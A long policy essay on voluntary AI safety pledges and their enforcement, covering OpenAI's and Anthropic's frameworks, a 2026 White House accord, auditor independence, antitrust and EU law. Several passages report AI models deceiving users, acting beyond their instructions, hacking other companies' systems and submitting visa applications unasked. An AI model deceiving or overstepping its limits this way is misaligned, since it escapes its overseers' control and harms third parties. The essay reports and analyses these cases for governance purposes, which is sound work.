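### Measuring a loaf and measuring a model

Anyone can buy a loaf and pay a laboratory to measure its sodium without the baker's consent, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Researchers often rely on labels to save money, as they did in Australia and Argentina, but a baker who prints a false figure risks being caught.

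Once an AI model is on sale, outsiders can test some promises in a similar way, by checking whether its images carry a watermark or whether it helps with requests it should refuse. The Future of Life Institute bases part of its ratings on standard tests of this kind, including some from Stanford University. These tests are the closest thing in AI to a laboratory analysis, but a good result is less conclusive. Unlike a laboratory, which finds all the sodium in its sample, a tester may miss the request that would make a model do something dangerous.

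Tests of the finished product cannot show how a company guards its weights, what it does with a model before release, or whether it ignored a warning, so the raters depend on the company for this information. The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It rates Anthropic's Seoul framework "substantially implemented" because Anthropic said so in the survey. It does not rate spending on weight security, because companies rarely disclose it.

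Britain's urine surveys used PABA tablets to detect incomplete samples. Researchers who read AI companies' documents have no similar way to tell how much a company has left out.

The urine surveys also measured salt intake, which the policy was meant to reduce. The equivalent for AI would be the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. Even a company that kept every promise might have reduced that risk by very little.

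Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define success precisely, suit each company's role, and require evidence the public can check, such as a report six months after signing. Regular reports would bring AI pledges roughly up to the standard of Britain's Responsibility Deal, but checking how a company protects its model weights would require an inspector with access to its systems.

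## Companies' own safety thresholds and the clauses that loosen them

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so they can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safety work fell behind, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Seven months later, however, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in its safety tests.

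### From a threshold to a halt

A typical framework has four parts: a dangerous ability that serves as a threshold, a test for that ability, the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold, and a promise to wait if those safeguards are missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area.

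In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack by itself on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores it has fixed in advance. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, it tests a version that rarely refuses requests. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a closer study, such as an assessment by outside experts. If the model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. These might include monitoring users or giving access only to people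 it trusts. If the model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. The advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Under OpenAI's framework, scores are only one input to a "holistic judgment", and careful people could disagree about whether a safeguard sufficiently minimises a risk.

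OpenAI had to use the Critical threshold in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Eleven days later, the company said it was pausing some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has also described a two-week pause in certain training, including some of Astra's, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the pause to better isolate its training systems and monitor them more closely. It also began requiring each model to pass an alignment test, which checks whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended, before OpenAI's own staff can use it.

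OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The threshold evidently affected what the company did, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise exactly. The framework requires a halt if a model is Critical, but OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out, and it paused only some of its training.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the "medium" category. It also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI now deals with that risk through other policies.

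The most criticised change concerned competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

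These conditions make the clause narrower than the short version suggests, but they set no fixed minimum standard. Suppose a soup maker promises to keep its soup below 400 milligrams of sodium a serving unless a rival sells saltier soup, in which case its soup only has to be less salty than the rival's. If the rival's soup has 700 milligrams, the soup maker can go up to 690 and still keep its promise. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this either, because the company can argue that customers would eat the salt anyway once the rival's soup is on sale.

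Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses the clause. When the advisory group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", so a model can look more acceptable because similar ones are already on the market.

Other companies have also made their promises depend on competitors. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta, in its framework from the same month, promised to stop developing a model only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, the promise might not cover a model that only matched what a rival already offered.

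Revisions can also add detail. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of critical thresholds and explained more fully how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another set of capability levels to track.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would need. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause both development and release.

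The company revised the policy several times before it abandoned that promise. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In March 2025 it added new thresholds, and in May it narrowed its main security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Some of these changes tightened the policy and others loosened it, but none removed the commitment to pause.

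Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for AI that could help an expert team create a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it will not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It could take all of these precautions without meeting the standard it recommends.

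An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
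- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out the situation that worries people most, a close race in which one rival is careless. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, but it had always had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't oblige it to do anything.

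OpenAI's and Anthropic's conditions also work differently when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it confirms that a rival has weaker safeguards, whereas Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only once it has strong evidence that they are careful. If two soup makers could not find out how much salt the other used, a rule like OpenAI's would keep the salt out and a rule like Anthropic's would allow it. This uncertainty is common because AI companies disclose little about many of their precautions.

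In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors. An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an independent researcher would need. Anthropic's executives, board and trust judge whether a report meets those conditions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review itself and approve the reviewers.

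Both companies describe their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) says its main framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so some of its promises remain voluntary even where a law now requires companies to follow a framework.

### Would stopping alone help?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. It says that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic concedes that the situation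 it fears "has not yet arisen".

Stopping alone is expensive for the company, just as cutting salt alone lowered the soup maker's profit from 10 to 7. Anthropic claims that the public may lose as well.

This can happen if the rival's product is worse. Suppose soup makers A and B have 100 customers each. A's soup contains 600 milligrams of sodium a serving, and B's contains 800. If everyone has one serving, they consume 140,000 milligrams in total. A then cuts its soup to 400 milligrams. If all its customers stay, the total falls to 120,000. If half of them leave for B, it returns to 140,000, and if more than half leave, people consume more sodium than before the cut.

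The argument therefore depends on how much business a careful company would lose and how much more dangerous its rivals are. Neither is known for AI, though in Gan's model acting alone achieved part of the benefit of a common rule. It also matters who makes the argument, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and that belief favours the course that costs it least.

### When every promise depends on the others

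Critics worry about what happens when several companies reason this way. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies more reason to loosen their commitments further. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

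Conditional promises can still be useful. Suppose each soup maker promises to sell lower-salt soup as long as the other does, and each can quickly see and copy what the other does. A firm that puts the salt back can't expect to earn 12 for long, because its rival will do the same. If both firms are also in danger when both are careless, breaking their promises leaves them worse off than keeping them, so neither has a lasting reason to cheat.

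But the two firms also keep their promises if neither ever cuts its salt, since each can say it is waiting for the other. If A and B have each promised to cut salt only if all their competitors do, a third soup maker that never promised anything releases both of them if it doesn't cut its salt. All three can then end up at the standard of the least careful one, even though the other two were willing to do better.

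Anthropic's promise to match its rivals has this weakness, because it applies only if *all* competitors at the same level are careful. If xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, which all got an F from the Future of Life Institute in July, came close to building a highly capable model without improving its safety, that promise would no longer bind Anthropic. Anthropic's promise to wait when it is clearly ahead would still apply, but only while it kept that lead.

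Some evidence suggests that companies are converging on a looser standard. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed these policies and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Competition may have contributed, but so may growing demand from governments, and people disagree about whether military work makes AI less safe.

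Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He supported the critics' case, accusing both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He is one former employee among thousands, but he had worked at both companies that were revising their promises.

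### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

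OpenAI probably gave something up by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says that people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks it carries out without human help. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

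Several circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation, so its customers already had new models. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another accident soon after the summer's incident could have been expensive.

Customers also had reason to dislike this model's faults, since a business that gives an AI system access to its files does not want it to lie about its work or exceed its instructions. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product it considers defective, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model that customers loved and that endangered other people.

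Still, the case counts against the view that acting alone is always too risky for a developer. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, even though Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI released its flagship model the following month. This shows that a leading company can survive a short delay, but not that it could survive an open-ended one.

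Outsiders cannot test the model and can confirm little beyond the fact that OpenAI did not release it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for "major deployments", which do not include a cancelled model, and provides for outside testing only when it thinks a deployment warrants it. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the news, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. That makes it somewhat less likely that the company cancelled the model for publicity, but the reasons still come from OpenAI. If it had quietly released the model after the same tests, the public might never have known that the model had failed them.

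### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

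Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's announcement cited the February decision to drop the commitment to pause. The center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker; the computer scientist Judea Pearl; Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Six days later, the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures.

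The coalition is broad, so it is hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's view, but it is also harder to say what the signatories want Anthropic to do. Some want AI development to stop, while others object to one company having so much power. A few work for or run other AI companies.

The statement is correct that Anthropic weakened its pledges. The claim that it did so "quietly" is hard to defend, because Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy on its website the day it took effect and published the reasons. Anthropic still defends the change as it did then, by arguing that pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead.

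The statement's conclusion depends on what Anthropic is compared with. Anthropic's C+ in July was the Future of Life Institute's highest grade, but a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe. The statement focuses on Anthropic on the grounds that no other developer presents itself as a safety company in the same way. That makes a broken promise more embarrassing for Anthropic, but other companies could also learn that they attract less criticism by making fewer promises.

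Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history, raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement probably came too late to affect the price much. But investors had known for nine months that the company had dropped its promise to pause, and any damage this did to its reputation did not prevent a record sale.

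## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, promised to monitor their models and to have an outside auditor check the monitoring. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Its first deadlines fall on 31 December, so nobody can yet judge whether the companies have complied. The accord does not slow AI development, although leaders of several of these companies had called for a joint slowdown that month.

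### Calls to slow down together

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little human help, had hacked into other companies' systems. OpenAI paused some training after the best-known case, the Hugging Face incident. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes growing pressure on the administration over these incidents and new data centres, five weeks before the midterm elections.

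In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and others called for developers to slow down together, but they disagreed on what had to happen first. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Musk had also signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer announced a pause, and Musk announced xAI that July.

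The case for acting together rested on an argument Anthropic had made in February, that a company that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI was still willing to hold back a single model on its own. It halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the accord, and Altman told CNBC on the day of the signing that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

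Anyone who calls for a joint slowdown has to do nothing until the others agree, so these calls are weak evidence that any of the companies would have slowed down. Amodei's request for a waiver is slightly better evidence, because a waiver would have removed one excuse for not trying.

The White House did not offer to organise a slowdown. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development. He described a race with China that had no "second place". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

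### Four points on one page

The accord is one page long and starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). This is almost the opposite of the premise of the September calls, that no company could achieve safety alone.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four points at length. Each company promises to:

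1. "implement robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should deal with "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not hack into systems
2. "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who makes the same check from outside
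4. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving reports from all of these people and overseeing them

Including training in the first point is valuable because a model can do damage before its release. The third point goes further than the 2023 White House pledge, which included outside testing of models but not outside checks on a company's own monitoring.

The internal team and the auditor both assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the weakness is that the company decides what it intends. If a soup maker hired an auditor on the same terms, the auditor could confirm that the scales are accurate and that every pot contains the 700 milligrams of sodium in the recipe, but would have no reason to object to that amount. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the accord also sets no point at which a company must stop.

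Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. OpenAI, for example, already had an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that oversaw safety decisions. If all six companies have such committees in January, that will be weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

The list of signatories has gaps too. More than a dozen AI and technology chief executives attended the White House meeting (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but only six companies signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese or European developer.

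### What stands behind the promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, but the accord doesn't specify any. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

This is a weaker backstop than the British government's threats over salt, when ministers said they would act if companies ignored the targets. The accord sets no date for a law and specifies no failure that would trigger one, and the president had just ruled out limits on the technology. In the soup makers' example, the firms would have little reason to think p, the probability of a law, was high. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks.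 But Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also welcomed the accord as "in many ways a positive step", but noted that it leaves questions open, including who checks that the companies comply. Trump first suggested a board of about ten people. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

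A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). This prompted the task force's first "action", which came before the group formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

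Having a government body ask questions is an improvement on the Responsibility Deal, under which British food companies reported their own progress once a year. But a body that asks companies to report incidents still relies on them to notice what their models did and admit it.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord included no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The dates correspond to the four points as follows.

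| Point in the accord | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

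Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Its deadlines do not change that, but they make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, it will have missed a deadline it publicly agreed to.

The dates are easy to meet. The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive the first report two years later and still comply. The board meeting is only an aim. The minimum standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own.

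Even full compliance in January would therefore show only that the companies had set up the agreed procedures, not that the procedures worked. A better test would come later, when an auditor finds a serious problem shortly before a profitable release.

### Who hires the auditor

Under the December terms, each company hires its own auditor. Neither the four points nor the December dates give the government a say in the choice or provide another source of payment. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on that client.

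An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this can matter. Factories there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a trial with 473 factories. Half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

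Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay. The trial is still good evidence that an outside audit can be close to worthless when the company being checked controls the auditor.

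American law on company accounts deals with part of the problem. Since 2002 it has required a listed company's independent directors, not its executives, to appoint the auditor and set the fee. It also created a separate body to inspect audit firms. Under the accord, independent directors receive the auditor's reports, but the published points don't require them to choose the auditor, and nobody inspects the auditors. Independent directors also answer to shareholders, so they have good reason to want honest accounts but less reason to worry about an accident that would mostly harm other people.

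Financial auditors also work from shared accounting rules. AI auditors have no comparable rules, so two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether its controls were adequate.

Under the four points, the auditor reports its findings to the board, and there is no mention of publication. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on how to evade a company's monitoring would help a thief. But a company could publish the auditor's name, what the auditor had access to and whether any serious problems remained unsolved without helping anyone attack it.

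Publication would affect rivals as well as the public. As in the soup makers' example, some pledges hold only while each firm trusts the other to comply. An auditor who reports only to Google's board may improve Google's controls, but gives Anthropic no reason to believe that Google is being careful. Yet Anthropic's remaining promise to match its competitors' precautions depends on strong evidence about what they do.

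### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Some people in the debate have proposed a standards body that could write common rules for all AI developers and check that developers follow them. The US nuclear and chemical industries each tried a similar approach after a disaster, with very different results.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that operators accepted this because another serious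 accident anywhere could have shut them all down.

But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its top two executives left the next year. INPO's criticism carried far more weight once the regulator had acted.

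The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association required its members to sign up to principles on pollution and safety. In its early years, the scheme required no outside checks and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored the principles.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by how harmful it is, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. Between 1987 and 1996, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than companies outside it. The members had tended to be dirtier to begin with, so they should have had more easy improvements to make.

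Companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data did not capture, so this does not prove that the scheme made them worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later tried to correct for such differences in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants. This may be because membership improved companies' reputations whether or not they cleaned up, which reduced the pressure on them. The association later required outside certification of members' management systems.

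The accord includes outside auditors from the start, which puts it ahead of the early Responsible Care program. Its penalties are much closer to Responsible Care's than to INPO's, because no regulator can shut down an AI developer the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down Peach Bottom. The accord also lacks the mandatory reporting that both industries had. King and Lenox could check the chemical makers' promises only because a law required every large factory to publish its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care.

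INPO would also be hard to copy because AI companies compete with each other. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning how to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use commercially. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill faced the same difficulty when it recommended an INPO for offshore drilling. It also warned against giving the job to the oil industry's main trade association, because the association's lobbying undermined its credibility on safety standards. An AI standards body would probably need to employ its own full-time inspectors and stay out of lobbying.

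### Is a joint slowdown legal?

On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Associated Press reports that they accused the companies of an illegal agreement among competitors, citing the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development. To the subscribers, a slowdown means paying the same price for a product that improves more slowly.

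The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers' first difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that a case needs facts suggesting that competitors agreed to act alike, not just evidence that they did so. Several executives who say in public that everyone should slow down may only share an opinion. Asking the government for a law is also generally protected, even when the law would restrict competition.

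An actual pact to delay new models would be much riskier legally, and good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be relying on a very similar argument.

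Amodei's proposed waiver would remove this risk for talks about safety. But competitors can use such talks for other purposes. American carmakers agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution controls, supposedly to speed up progress. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the arrangement to delay the equipment, so that none would have to spend money on it before the others. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A waiver for AI developers could likewise protect an agreement to keep prices high or not to compete on safety.

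In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Regulators could use guidance to say in advance that they would not object if, for instance, companies warned each other about a new way to break into a model. Guidance would be enough for most safety work, but it would not stop private lawsuits such as the subscribers', and regulators would be unlikely to approve an agreement on release dates.

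The accord avoids most of these problems because each company promises to control its own models, and none promises its rivals that it will wait. The FTC enforces antitrust law, so its chairman's involvement probably reassures the companies too, though it gives them no immunity. British bakers could similarly all cut salt on the same timetable without making an agreement among themselves, because a public agency had set the targets.

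### The complaint from smaller developers

Common rules can protect the companies that help to write them. Suppose an auditor and a monitoring team cost $10 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, and 25 percent for one that earns $40 million. The larger developer could sincerely support the rule and still gain an advantage from it.

In August 2026, the White House and the largest AI developers had agreed on an earlier voluntary framework for the government to review new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Smaller AI companies objected because they would struggle to prepare for rules they could not read.

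The accord itself puts no burden on small companies, because only the six signatories have to pay for auditors. The complaint will matter more if Congress turns the four points into law and bases the requirements on the signatories' existing practices. Developers that let anyone download their models would find it especially hard to meet a legal duty to monitor models "during deployment", since they cannot see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

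A law could exempt small companies, as Britain's levy exempts makers that sell less than a million litres of soft drinks a year. But a small AI company with a very capable model might do far more harm than a small drinks company, so a threshold based on what the model can do would match the risk better than one based on revenue.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

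The alerts could be the accord's most useful part. The American task force asks developers to report incidents to the government, whereas a shared alert could let other developers fix the same weakness before their own agents exploit it. The value of these alerts depends on which incidents count as serious and how quickly a company has to tell the others.

Neither the United States nor China, where most leading developers are based, signed the call. Google and Meta did not sign either. Both companies have promised Trump that they will hire outside auditors, but they have not joined the Paris promise to share alerts. Microsoft has joined the Paris promise but has not made the one to Trump.

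## The laws behind the AI pledges

By December 2026, some of the AI developers' pledges had legal backing, while others had almost none. European law comes closest to a real deterrent. California's law requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but its fines are tiny compared with their revenue. The US federal government tests new models under rules it has not published.

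| Pledge | Law written to back it |
|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | None |
| Seoul safety frameworks (2024) | California requires similar frameworks, and New York will from January 2027 |
| European code of practice (2025) | The EU's AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US testing before release (2026) | None |
| The accord (September 2026) | None, though its text suggests there may be one later |
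| Paris Call (November 2026) | None |

General law fills some of the gaps. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. Facebook paid the agency $5 billion in 2019, about 9 percent of the previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 order about privacy. Breaking a pledge can therefore be expensive even if no statute covers that pledge specifically. But a first broken promise usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and most AI pledges are so vague that it is hard to prove a company has broken them.

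### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic computer calculations. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

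Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not a company has signed any voluntary commitment.

The voluntary part is a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, or else it must prove compliance by "alternative adequate means". Unlike the soup maker that never signs a pledge, a developer that refuses the code still has the same duties.

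Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The choice is less free than the word "voluntary" suggests, but the compulsion comes from the Act rather than the Commission.

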